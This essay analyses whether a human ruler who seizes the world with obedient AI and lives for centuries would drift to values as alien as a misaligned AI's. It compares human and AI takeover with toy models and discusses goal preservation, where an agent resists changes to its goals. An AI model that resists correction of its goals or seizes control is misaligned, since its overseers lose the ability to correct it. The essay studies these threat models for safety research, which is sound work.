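# Value drift in human rulers who live indefinitely, enhance themselves or upload

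## The question and the terms it needs

Value drift in human rulers is a topic in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do large-scale harm and how to prevent it. Researchers there often compare two disasters. In one, AI systems take control of the world and pursue their own goals. In the other, a person takes control with the help of AI systems that obey him. Many people think the human ruler would be less bad because he would at least want roughly what humans want. That judgment is based on his values when he takes power. But the same technology might let him live for centuries, raise his intelligence, run as software or rewrite his own desires, and he would then rule according to whatever values he had come to hold.

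Suppose that a president in his sixties uses AI to make himself sole ruler of his country and then of the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists heads of state among the people most likely to try this. It points out that even today's dictators rely on other people to keep them in power, whereas a workforce of AI systems could be loyal to one man. At the start the president wants admiration, a country that stays ahead of its rivals, wealth for his children and revenge on a few old enemies, and five hundred years later he is still in office.

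Medicine explains part of this. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains another part with the idea of "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who hold power securely for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. If the periods keep doubling, the president passes year 500 during the sixth. By then he does not die of old age, his machines stop rebellions before they start, and no foreign army exists to invade. Most of what used to change a regime's course is gone, leaving the chance that the ruler himself comes to want something else.

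### The argument in steps

This debate compares human rulers with a misaligned AI, which is an AI system whose goals differ from those its makers meant it to have. Misalignment can arise by accident, because developers shape AI systems by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour, and a system can pick up drives that fit the rewards but not the developers' wishes. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) gives examples from training on automatically scored tasks, such as a drive to make progress minute by minute or an aversion to anything the task does not strictly require. A system that ran the world on such drives could, even without malice, use the future for something with almost no value from a human point of view. AI takeover means that AI systems seize lasting control of the world and act on their own goals, while human takeover means that one person or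 a small group seizes that control.

The president's AI systems are aligned with him and do what he wants thoroughly, which is why his wants matter so much. An eccentric king in the past had only limited power to act on his eccentricities. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a related point about machines. If a system pursues its own long-term aims extremely hard, alien motivations are a problem, and so are human-like motivations with even minor flaws.

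The argument that drift undermines the case for human control then runs as follows.

1. People prefer human control to control by a misaligned AI because humans share values with them.
2. A ruler's values would change over centuries.
3. The change could take his values as far from ours as a misaligned AI's would be.
4. So the preference for human control weakens, at least where the human in control is a ruler who lasts.

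Premise 1 is a claim about people's reasons. The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), reports that most people who answered him gave this reason for fearing unaligned AI more than unaligned humans, but could say little about why they believed it. Davidson's fuller version is that we know roughly how human values vary, and that most people like happiness, games, love and friendship, but we know far less about what future AI systems will care about. Someone might prefer human control for a different reason, for instance because a misaligned AI might kill everybody, and the argument gives that person no reason to change his mind. Davidson himself leans the other way. He thinks an AI takeover would plausibly be less bad than a human one, partly because humans are more prone to sadism and revenge, so he has no preference for human control that drift could weaken.

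Almost anyone would accept premise 2, but very little follows from it, since even a ruler who stops liking opera at ninety satisfies it. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, particularly the words "as far". Nobody has settled how far a misaligned AI's values would be from ours. Davidson doubts that AI would care about anything truly strange, since he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AI systems learn. If he is right, the ruler's values would not have to drift as far to be as distant from ours as the AI's. Hanson expects ordinary human descendants to have very different values from ours before long, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), asks whether the usual reasons for distrusting an AI's values are also reasons to distrust most other humans' values.

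The word "could" in premise 3 also needs a number before anyone can act on it. Let *H* be the worth of a future under a human ruler who keeps recognisably human values, and let *A* be the worth of a future under a misaligned AI, with *H* greater than *A*. Let *p* be the probability that the ruler's values end up as bad as the AI's. Human control is then worth (1 − *p*)*H* + *pA*, and its advantage over AI control is

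(1 − *p*)(*H* − *A*).

A 30% chance of drift that extreme removes 30% of the advantage. Even a very high *p* does not make the advantage negative, so the four steps can weaken the preference but cannot reverse it. Reversing it would require the further claim that a changed ruler might be worse than the AI. The formula also ignores the time before the ruler changes, which still counts in his favour. That time counts for less the longer civilisation lasts. A good first century is a tenth of a thousand-year future but a negligible part of a million-year one.

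### Four routes of change

The simplest route is a long life with nothing else altered. The president stops ageing and goes on having experiences, forming habits and losing friends, as people already do over seventy or eighty years. Any change would be slow, with no particular moment at which he might notice it and object. It would also be hard to undo, because nobody can remove two centuries of experience from a living brain. Whether long life changes values much is in dispute. Forethought's essay lists immortality among the things that would hold values in place, on the ground that death and succession have so far been the main check on any one set of values. The argument about drift, by contrast, depends on values changing a good deal within a single life.

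Enhancement is a change to the body or brain that raises capacities above the normal human range. Strictly speaking, a much longer life is one form of enhancement, but drugs, implants and gene therapies that improve memory, concentration or intelligence work differently enough to be discussed separately. A ruler would use these to gain ability, and any change in his values would be a side effect. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), observe that humans seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, rather than keeping goals separate. A treatment that alters how a ruler thinks might therefore alter what he cares about. The change could happen within months, one upgrade at a time. He could reverse some upgrades by stopping a drug or switching off an implant, but he would have to agree to lose some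 of his mental ability.

An emulation, or upload, is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Forethought's essay describes a scenario in which Stalin uploaded himself in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A perfect copy would at first want what the original wanted, so uploading need not change values by itself, but it changes the conditions under which they change later. Electronic hardware can pass signals far faster than neurons can, and an emulation running at a hundred times human speed would experience five centuries in five years. Uploading is in one respect the most reversible of the routes, because someone can save the mind on the day of the scan and restart it later. A ruler who wanted no change at all could also use the saved copy to keep their values fixed.

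The last route is deliberate self-editing, in which the ruler chooses his own future values. People do a weak version of this now when they choose new friends, take up meditation or stop reading a newspaper that makes them angry. Forethought's essay predicts that future people will be able to set their beliefs and preferences precisely, most easily if they are digital and their preferences are stored in code. Its example is a zealot who makes himself incapable of doubting his religion. Such a change could be instant. It would be technically easy to undo, since whoever can write the edit can write its opposite, but the edited ruler may not want it undone. If he has given himself a wish to obey his religious teacher and a second wish to keep the first, he will refuse. A ruler whose values changed over an ordinary long life, by contrast, might miss his younger self's outlook and have no way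 to get it back.

A real ruler could combine these. The president might take anti-ageing treatments for a century, upload when the technology seemed safe, and start editing himself only once he was software and editing was easy.

### Drift, reflective change and lock-in

Values here are what a person or an AI wants for its own sake and would act to bring about, as distinct from beliefs about how to get it. If the president gives up tanks for trade because he now thinks trade will make his country greater, his beliefs have changed but he still values his country's greatness. His values would change if he stopped caring whether his country is great.

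The EA Forum's entry *Value drift*, on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines the term broadly as any change in the values of a person or community, including changes for the better. LessWrong's *Value drift*, from a related site, extends the term to AI systems and adds that values often change in ways nobody originally intended. The argument about rulers needs a narrower definition, because people who favour human control do not object to a ruler who grows wiser. So value drift here means a change in values that the earlier self would not endorse, even with full information about how it came about. Reflective change means a change through learning or reasoning that the earlier self would endorse.

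Suppose the president takes a drug for insomnia, and over thirty years it flattens his affection for his children until he no longer minds what happens to them. This is drift, because the man who took power would be horrified if he were told the whole story. Suppose instead that he starts out thinking the suffering of animals does not matter, spends a decade on the arguments and the biology, and changes his mind. This is reflective change if the man who took power would accept the new view after following the same reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants more reflective change in the minds that will run the future, and favours AI systems whose values shift through moral argument over any attempt to lock in the values people hold now.

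Where the line between the two falls depends on who is judging. Suppose the president begins as a fierce nationalist and by year 200 cares about every country equally. His younger self would call this treason against everything he fought for, while his older self calls it growing up and thinks the younger man too bigoted to be worth asking. Most outsiders would probably side with the older man. By the definition above, though, the change is drift as long as the younger man would still reject it knowing all the facts, so drift doesn't always mean getting worse.

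It is also unclear which earlier self should judge the changes in a ruler's values. Over five centuries, the ruler might approve of each decade's small change, while the man he was in year 0 would reject the sum of all fifty. For the argument about takeover, the man of year 0 is the natural judge, because people have his values in mind when they say they would rather have a human in charge. But loyalty to an earlier self can go too far. Carlsmith deliberately takes the idea to an absurd extreme, imagining a person who would trust nobody with power except himself at this exact moment, before he reads another book or falls in love.

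Giving the man of year 0 "full information" is also a problem, because someone would have to teach him enough to follow three hundred years of reasoning, and the teaching might change his values before he gave his verdict.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of uncertainty, as the point after which powerful actors could plausibly come to hold a much narrower range of values than before. The philosopher Toby Ord instead defines it as the point when key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Ord's definition depends on who is able to make a change, which makes it awkward to apply to rulers. If a president could free the world tomorrow but never will, their definition counts this as lock-in and Ord's does not. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their definition does not distinguish a ruler who makes his first impulse permanent from a society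 that has thought for centuries, remains willing to listen, and is merely unlikely to change its mind.

For example, the president might lock in his values in year 40 by editing himself so that he will always put his own family's rule first and will always want to. Before the edit, he could have gone in many directions, and might even have given up power. Very few of those possibilities remain afterwards. The date matters because lock-in stops further drift but preserves any that has already happened. A ruler who fixes his values in his first year preserves the ones people thought they were judging, but by year 400 he could have very different values that those people never had a chance to judge.

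### Three ways to be alien

Alien values are values whose full pursuit would leave almost nothing that people today care about. People also call a ruler's values alien in weaker or different senses, and switching between these senses can make premise 3 look stronger or weaker than it is.

One standard for value drift is how far the ruler's values have moved from their original ones. By this standard, a sadist who slowly becomes gentle has drifted far, even though other people would welcome the change.

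A second standard, which the definition uses, is distance from most people's values. A zealot who takes power wanting every planet covered with shrines, and never changes his mind, has not drifted from his own original values but is very far from nearly everyone else's. "Most people" has to mean people alive today, or at the latest on the day of the takeover. According to Forethought's essay, a dictator could have his population designed to endorse him after advanced AI, so a poll of his subjects in year 500 might find perfect agreement.

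Readers also judge a ruler's values by their own sense of good and bad, and thoughtful readers can disagree about whether those values are alien or admirable. Suppose the president comes to want all minds in a state of permanent bliss, inside simulations, with no contact with the real world. According to Carlsmith, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would count nearly everything of value in that future as lost, while some of Carlsmith's friends would endorse it.

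The steps of the argument use different standards. Premise 2 concerns how far the ruler's values move from where they began, and premise 3 concerns how far they end up from everyone else's. The choice between human and AI control in the conclusion depends on which futures the person choosing thinks are good. A psychologist who tracks someone from age thirty to seventy measures the first kind of change. A very large change of that kind might bring a ruler closer to ordinary human values, take him further from them, or lead him to a different but still thoroughly human way of life.

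## Arguments that human values would drift as far as an AI's

Robin Hanson argues that anyone who fears AI because its values may differ from ours should fear our own descendants for the same reason. His argument isn't about dictators or long lives. It starts from three assumptions about whole societies, which he set out in 2023:

1. Humans are culturally very plastic. Anthropologists have found people living by a huge range of values.
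2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at a rate that roughly tracked technological and economic change.
3. Technological and economic change will speed up more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.

If all three hold, our descendants will soon want very different things than we do, with or without AI. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases several conversations in which Hanson defended this view and put rough figures on it. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. A few hundred years ago a doubling took 1,000 years, and 20,000 years ago it took 250,000. If growth sped up fifty times, the economy would double every three or four months. If values sped up as much, they would change as much in a decade as they now do in five centuries. People alive now would then share the world with descendants who were more powerful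 and had different aims.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked Hanson what had changed so much since ancient times. Hanson listed the old gods, respect for elders and family lines, and obedience to authority. He said people now care more about romance and less about family duty, and that many ancients would dislike how we command nature. He explains such changes by selection among cultures. Groups whose customs suit their circumstances grow, and other groups copy them, so new circumstances favour new customs. Foragers who took up farming also took up obedience and hierarchy. Hanson says that now people are rich, they have returned to forager customs at home but kept farming customs at work.

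On this account, reasoned argument has little effect on values. Hanson has pointed out that people knew many of the arguments for today's values long before they adopted those values. If he is right, most past change in values was not reflective. But the inference is shaky. An argument against slavery may persuade far more people once machines can do the work that slaves did, because acting on it then requires less sacrifice, and those people may still be changing their minds for the reason they give.

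Hanson also thinks AI systems will be less strange than people fear. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he uses "genes" to mean anything that shapes the behaviour of later generations, and says that most human "genes" have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now training AI systems to value laughter, friendship, law and liberty. Hanson counts these systems as our descendants because they will help build the next ones and pass those values on. He compares people who want to stop this to someone who forbids emigration from Earth because space colonists might one day outnumber those who stayed. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) attributes much of the hostility to AI to prejudice against metal minds and fear of change.

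Katja Grace, an AI researcher, objected to Hanson's argument. She suggested that the values that change a lot are mostly means to an end, and that a core, such as enjoying one's experiences, has changed much less. She wouldn't mind coming to like different foods as long as she still ate food she liked. She added that AI systems could want anything at all, whereas humans are a particular kind of animal. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people can't tell which of their goals are the core ones. For example, they can't tell whether they want money so that others will like them, or want others to like them so that they can make money. He also asked how general a value has to be before its loss matters. A person might accept the loss of one song if hip hop survives, the loss of hip hop if music survives, and the loss of music if people still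 enjoy something complex that takes skill. Hanson knows of no principle for deciding where to stop.

That question is a problem for his own argument too. Anyone can pick a level of detail at which everything has changed since ancient Greece, or one at which nothing has. The definition of alien values avoids that choice, and the values of past societies mostly don't fit the definition. Mowshowitz told Hanson he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, though not very happy about it. He also thought some items on Hanson's list were changes in beliefs rather than values. A Greek who worshipped Apollo to get good harvests would stop once he learned that worship made no difference, but he would want the harvests as much as before. Hanson answered that most people's attitudes to marriage, war and death aren't calculated that way. Even so, history has plenty of examples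 of large changes in human values, but few, if any, of those values becoming alien. Hanson needs the acceleration in his third assumption to conclude that future changes will make them alien.

### A ruler who outlives the generations

All of Hanson's evidence concerns populations, whose members die. If everyone in a society settled on their values by the age of 25, but each generation grew up slightly different from its parents, the society could have entirely new values after a thousand years without any adult changing his mind. A historian who looked only at the beginning and the end could not tell it apart from a society in which every adult kept changing. The difference is crucial for an undying president, because in the first society he would still have the values of his youth. Hanson himself has remarked that most drift in human values comes from new humans.

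A secure ruler has no rivals, and so also escapes the selection that Hanson describes. Hanson told Grace that the paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips, is a cartoonish extreme because no evolutionary setting would favour it. A tribe that took up a ruinous custom would shrink or lose a war, but the president can keep one for three centuries. The absence of competition therefore removes one of the main causes of value change and also one of the main limits on it.

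In an EA Forum discussion, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, said he thinks technology and economics changed societies far more over the last ten thousand years than random drift in values did. He roughly guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society would have changed less than half as much between 10,000 BC and AD 1000. He adds that random drift might matter more, relative to other causes, if selection pressures became much weaker. He also thinks human biology strongly biases people towards certain values, and that AI systems need not share this bias.

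That bias matters so much because even a weak pull back can limit how far values drift. Hanson has compared the historical trend to a random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction, and sees no obvious limit to it. Suppose a ruler's values move this way by a typical distance *s* each year. After *t* years, they will typically be *s*√*t* from where they began, which is 10*s* after one century and about 22*s* after five. The distance grows more and more slowly but without limit, and if the values can move in three or more independent ways, they may never return to where they began. If biology also pulls them back each year by 1% of the distance they have moved, the typical distance levels off at about 7*s*.

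These numbers are invented, but Hanson and Garfinkel disagree largely about whether such a pull exists and how strong it is. A ruler who only stops ageing keeps whatever pull his body and brain exert, while one who alters his brain or runs as software may weaken it. In a passage that a commenter quoted to Garfinkel, Hanson says that emulations would inherit human plasticity and might gain more through direct changes to the brain. Hanson's conclusion might therefore hold for an enhanced or uploaded president, but for a cause that has no precedent in the historical record. The record of past societies is very weak evidence about a president who merely lives a long time, and evidence about how individual adults change is much more useful.

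The president would also have some control over the pace of change around him. No past generation could choose whether the economy doubled every 15 years or every 1,000. A world ruler could slow growth, which would also slow his drift if his values respond to new circumstances.

### Carlsmith's reply to Hanson

Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from developers training AI systems for human jobs to the claim that those systems will have human-like values. He also suspects that the ancient Greeks, once they had thought it over, would be less horrified by us than Hanson supposes. But he finds Hanson's claim about future humans interesting, and grants for the sake of argument that human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants made a world with nothing in it that we valued. Carlsmith says that if we care whether the future is good, this would give us a reason to steer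 the values of future people more than we do now, not a reason to relax about AI.

Hanson usually replies that we are glad the Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith thinks our gladness proves nothing, because almost any creature is glad of the process that gave it its values. If we carelessly produced a civilisation that wanted to maximise suffering, its members would be grateful that we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad they hadn't fixed our values, after learning everything we could teach them. On a hopeful view, Aristotle would come to agree with us about slavery, so preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't give this answer, because he says reason had little to do with how values changed. If the Greeks would still be horrified after full reflection, their failure to control us was a loss for them and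 an odd model to follow.

Carlsmith wants to leave room for changes that we would endorse on reflection, so he does not conclude that anyone should fix today's values in place. He also remains uneasy about steering people who don't exist yet. That unease makes more sense when one person does the steering. Many people take part when "we" steer future values, and they can check one another, but if the president does it, he is both the person whose drift worries us and the only one with the power to prevent it. People who accept Carlsmith's reply would have to act before the takeover, by stopping anyone from gaining that position or by influencing what a future ruler could do to himself.

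Hanson told Grace that controlling future values seemed neither feasible nor fair. Parents shape their children but also let them choose, and he thinks it would have gone badly if people in 1960 had tried to decide what all later computers could be like. His larger fear is that humanity will agree worldwide to prevent strange futures, stay in the solar system and slowly decay. A commenter on *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* accepted that danger but thought that, in a future of a billion years, humanity could wait far longer than a decade to learn which changes in values are worth having. The same commenter described value drift as a misalignment between future and present society that would remain even if developers aligned AI, and that AI would bring on sooner.

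Hanson has since warned about cultural drift, including on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*). He worries mainly that modern cultures are losing the ability to sustain themselves, and he has become slightly more optimistic about a solution if human-level AI or emulations arrive before our civilisation declines. His concern differs from Carlsmith's, because a ruler whose regime lasts for a million years has solved the problem of survival, however much his values have changed.

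### Value fragility between humans

Value fragility is the claim that slightly different values lead to very different worlds when someone pursues them with great power. If this is true, a ruler's values wouldn't have to drift far to produce a very different world. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the claim about AI. He suggested, for example, that an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one ideal experience, repeated for ever.

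The general argument is that two similar sets of values will rank ordinary options in nearly the same order but may disagree about extreme ones. A very powerful agent can choose from a vastly larger range of options, most of them unlike anything people have met, and it will pick whichever ranks highest by its own values. If the two rankings disagree about such options, knowing that a world is the best possible by one would tell you almost nothing about how it ranks by the other. Carlsmith calls this extremal Goodhart, after the principle that a measure stops tracking its target when people optimize hard for it.

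Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't specific to AI. If slight differences in values ruin everything, so do slight differences between people. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison with train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can take any of them, but afterwards one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, a utilitarian and a religious believer both favour giving to charity, but if each could arrange the universe, the utilitarian might fill it with rats on heroin and the believer might fill it with people singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

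Whether small differences matter this much depends on the kind of values a ruler has. Suppose the president divides 100 units of resources between glory (*x* units) and friendship (*y* units). Everyone else wants some of both and values the result at √(*xy*). An equal split is best for them and gives them a value of 50.

Let the president care very slightly more about glory, and let his values be linear, so that he maximises

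0.51*x* + 0.49*y*.

Each unit he moves from friendship to glory gains him 0.02, and this is as true of the last unit as of the first. He therefore chooses (100, 0), and everyone else gets 0 of a possible 50. Now keep the weights and change the form, so that each good matters less to him the more of it he has:

0.51 ln *x* + 0.49 ln *y*.

He now chooses (51, 49), and the others get √2499, which is almost 50. Even a much larger difference in weights does less damage than the linear form did. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 he chooses (90, 10), and the others still get 30.

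Values of the form 0.51*x*^*r* + 0.49*y*^*r* fall between these two cases and approach the linear case as *r* approaches 1. At *r* = 0.9 the others still get 49, but at *r* = 0.99 they get about 13. So in this example a small difference in weights is disastrous only when the ruler treats the two goods as almost perfect substitutes. Giving friendship no weight at all could also produce a disaster, because he would then choose (100, 0) under either form. This is closer to Yudkowsky's case, in which the dislike of boredom is missing. The outcome also depends on what the others value. If they cared only about the total *x* + *y*, they would lose nothing when he chose (100, 0).

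Most people's wants roughly resemble the logarithmic case, since a second dinner is worth less to them than the first. The risk is that the president changes from one form to the other. Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares, who expects the first artificial minds to have many competing drives, with their final direction depending on how each mind resolves its inner conflicts. Carlsmith observes that this also describes humans. Suppose the president starts out liking parades, grandchildren and good food, but wants none of them without limit. With centuries to think and a brilliant AI adviser, he might decide that all of these were really about national greatness, and that more greatness is always better. He might approve of every step, and his year-0 self might too after hearing the reasoning. This would be reflective change by the earlier definitions, but it could still make his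 values alien.

Reflection might lead the president and everyone else to want much the same things, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. In a later essay he separates the claim that people who differ slightly now would still differ after reflection from the claim that slightly different values lead to very different worlds. Either could be true without the other. People might all converge on the same values even though any small error would be ruinous, or they might continue to differ slightly and never suffer for it.

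Carlsmith himself thinks that plenty of humans would do much better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser. He also questions whether powerful agents would optimise so hard. An agent might get 99% of what it wants from a tiny share of the resources and have little reason to fight over the rest. A ruler like that could leave most of the galaxy to other people, however strangely he used his own share. Carlsmith adds that people with different values ordinarily get along partly because none of them can rearrange everything. The worry about a ruler comes as much from losing that balance of power as from anything peculiar about his values.

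### Comparisons after the takeover

Hanson compares descendants with AI systems, and Carlsmith compares one person with another, but neither directly compares a human who seizes the world with an AI that does. Forethought notes that anyone who calls AI takeover bad for the long term must make such a comparison, because AI systems that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably build their own civilisation.

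Davidson compares humans and AIs mostly by what each would be like on the day of the takeover. He discusses later change briefly, in answer to an objection. The objection is that an AI that learns much more than we know might abandon values that had looked harmless, just as people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, a moral view that did not survive the growth of knowledge. Davidson thinks this objection gets too much weight, because humans who stayed in control might also change as they learned more, as they have before.

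Davidson's reply means that value change can't be counted against the AI alone, but it doesn't show that a human ruler's values would change as much as an AI's. Change through learning may also be reflective change rather than drift. The reply is most convincing for an enhanced ruler who learns about as much as the AI would, and less convincing for a president who lives to 500 with an ordinary brain and little interest in philosophy.

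He also suggests that a ruler might behave better once he is secure. People with dark personalities often hurt others because they gain from it, and they have nothing left to gain when they already have everything. A reply to Davidson on LessWrong uses the same reasoning to predict the opposite. Conquerors of the past were sometimes decent to their followers because they needed them, so a ruler who could replace everybody with machines might stop being decent to anyone. In both cases the ruler's circumstances change but his values stay the same. If the president became kinder or crueller in year 50, an observer could not tell from this alone whether his values had drifted. Power may also change a person's character, but that is a separate question, to be studied through experiments and the records of rulers.

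One commenter preferred Stalin to a paperclip maximiser because humans die and their children have a decent chance of wanting things to go well. Another replied that a human with advanced AI might not die. Another commenter saw hope in humanity's survival, because a terrible regime could still change for the better, while extinction would be final. If the ruler is immortal, that hope depends largely on his values changing. People who expect him to start out cruel should therefore want his values to drift somewhat, or at least want him to reflect on them.

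Long life could also lead a ruler to take more from the world without changing his values. One commenter argued that even the worst power-seekers seldom have strong preferences about distant galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well under a human dictator. Another objected that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would send machines to gather all the matter he could reach. A seventy-year-old president who fears death wants good doctors, but if he still fears it at seven hundred, he may want the galaxies as fuel, because no amount would be enough for him.

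One commenter doubted that human and AI takeovers would stay distinct, since any human who took over the world would be enhanced by AI. He imagined a technology billionaire who uses a brain implant and his company's AI model to make himself emperor, and wondered whether the resulting mind would want things that were good, bad or just alien and weird. Other commenters, discussing AI rulers, doubted that any AI that kept learning or improving itself would stay trustworthy over a long period. But one of them saw an advantage in appointing an AI that never changed, because power couldn't corrupt it. On this view, whether a ruler's values drift depends more on whether the ruler's mind keeps changing than on whether it began as a human brain.

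### How drift changes the ranking

An example with invented numbers shows how drift could reverse a preference for human rule. Let 1 be the best future that could be achieved, and suppose that human rule starts at 0.5. As the ruler's values drift, its worth decays towards 0.05, and half of the remaining gap disappears every 200 years. In year *t* human rule is then worth

*H*(*t*) = 0.05 + 0.45 × 2^(−*t*/200).

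AI rule is worth a constant 0.1. A third possibility is that the ruler fixes his values in year 100 and never changes again.

| Year | Ruler who keeps drifting | Ruler who freezes his values in year 100 | AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 634 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

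The drifting ruler starts to produce less value per year than the AI when 2^(−*t*/200) drops to 1/9, after about 634 years. Because of his early lead, the total value of human rule since the takeover stays ahead for about 2,600 years. Over a million years, however, human rule averages about half the value of AI rule.

The smooth curve could also describe rulers who each change all at once. The averages would be the same if every ruler stayed at 0.5 until a sudden drop to 0.05, with about a 0.35% chance of that drop each year. In this example, AI rule doesn't look better until year 634, when the chance that a ruler has changed reaches 89%, even though a changed ruler is only half as good as the AI.

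Over very long periods, where drift ends matters more than how fast it happens. If the half-life were 1,000 years instead of 200, the crossing would come after about 3,170 years, which is still short for a civilisation that might last millions of years. If drift stopped at 0.15 instead of 0.05, there would be no crossing at all. Hanson, Garfinkel and Carlsmith in effect disagree about this end point, which nobody has measured.

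The figure for AI rule is just as uncertain. Several of Davidson's commenters argued that it depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is fairly easy, an AI that takes over may have picked up many decent values, and its rule might be worth 0.3. The drifting ruler's rule would then be worth less than the AI's after only 170 years. If alignment is hard and AI rule is worth 0.01, his rule always remains worth more. The example also assumes that the AI does not drift. If the value of its rule decayed towards 0.05 at the same rate as the ruler's, human rule would always be worth more, though by a shrinking margin. An AI that kept building successors might well change, unless it took care to protect its goals.

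Freezing values looks very attractive in the table, partly because the ruler starts at 0.5. If a sadist started at 0.02 and drifted towards the same 0.05, drift would improve his values, and freezing would keep them at 0.02.

Freezing also has a drawback that the example leaves out, since a ruler who fixes his aims early acts on what he knew at the time. *A model of value drift* treats this as a choice in each period, when an agent either makes one irreversible decision or leaves it to the next generation. Later generations know more, but their preferences have drifted. The model can be applied to the president by treating his later selves as the later generations.

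Suppose, as a simplification, that the loss from a bad decision grows with the square of the error. Each year of waiting brings information that reduces the president's expected loss by *b*, while drift in his preferences increases it by *d*, with losses judged by his preferences in year 0. By that standard, waiting another year is worthwhile only if *b* is greater than *d*. If both stay constant, he should either decide at once or wait as long as possible. If he learns quickly at first and then more slowly, while his preferences drift at a steady rate, he should decide when *b* has fallen to *d*. By then his preferences will have drifted somewhat, and he will have to accept that in exchange for what he has learned.

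## Theories of minds that choose their own future values

The best-known theory of minds that choose their own future values predicts that a ruler who could rewrite his own desires would tend to keep the ones he started with. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their designers deliberately counteract them. One of these is goal preservation, in which an agent protects its present goals from change because it would do less to achieve them if it had different ones. In his example, a robot built to play chess would resist being made to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

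In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want people to die and he knows that he would kill some of them after taking it. He might be delighted with the pill once it had changed him, but he makes the decision by his present values. By the same reasoning, a nationalist president should turn down a treatment that would double his memory and end his attachment to his country.

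Goal preservation protects a ruler only against changes to his values that he can foresee. Gandhi knows what the murder pill would do to him, but a president who takes a sleeping drug for thirty years, and slowly stops caring about his children, is never offered anything he could recognise as a murder pill.

It also allows for bargains. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, lists some rare cases in which an agent would agree to new goals. A very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated one might prefer a partial change to destruction. A president who already rules the world is in neither position, but an upgrade that changes his values would also be a bargain. Suppose that what he achieves, by his present standards, is proportional to his ability multiplied by the share of his present values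 that he still pursues. An upgrade that makes him lose 1% of those values is then worthwhile if it raises his ability by slightly more than 1%. The bargain gets worse once he controls nearly everything, because extra ability then adds little to what he can achieve, while the lost values reduce it as much as before.

### Why a ruler differs from a chess robot

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals before protecting them. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he said that a machine that likes both chess and checkers must decide how to weigh one against the other. It can record the answer in a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and it then has an exact statement of its goals to preserve.

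Writing down an exact utility function would already be a large change for the president. He wants admiration, revenge and happy grandchildren in proportions that vary with his mood, and any fixed weights would permanently overrule some of his moods. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces this to evolution, which gave humans an immense variety of stand-ins for fitness, spread throughout the body, rather than a single utility function. According to the paper, having many values keeps a mind adaptable in an unpredictable world, so even a superintelligent AI would have reason to keep many. That is a good argument for a creature with rivals, but a ruler who has removed most of the surprises from his world could simplify his values and lose very little.

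A ruler also doesn't know all his goals. He may believe that he loves his country, then discover when the crowds stop cheering that he loved their approval instead. If he can't list his values, he can't check whether an upgraded successor would share them, and he might protect the wrong ones.

Some human goals are about oneself, and these can give people reasons to change. People want to be braver or less jealous, and smokers want to stop wanting cigarettes. *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* uses the example of someone with a pollen allergy, who has to care about pollen and would gladly take a drug that let him stop. The essay asks whether people's willingness to lose a concern is a good guide to whether it matters morally. That willingness would be a poor guide for a president who lies awake thinking about the prisoners he has tortured. He might see his guilt, like hay fever, as a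 nuisance that interrupts his work, and ask his doctors to remove it.

### Five hundred small steps

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines a more tempting offer, in which Gandhi gets a million dollars for taking a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1%. Gandhi accepts because he will still be a pacifist in practice and can save lives with the money. Then he gets the same offer again. The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, but the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has already taken five and minds murder slightly less. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor 5% more murderous than himself, he keeps taking pills until he is rampaging through Delhi.

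Alexander subtracts each 1% from Gandhi's original reluctance, so a hundred pills would remove all of it. In a gentler version, each self accepts a successor that keeps 99% of its own values. After *n* steps, the share of the first self's values that remains is

0.99^*n*.

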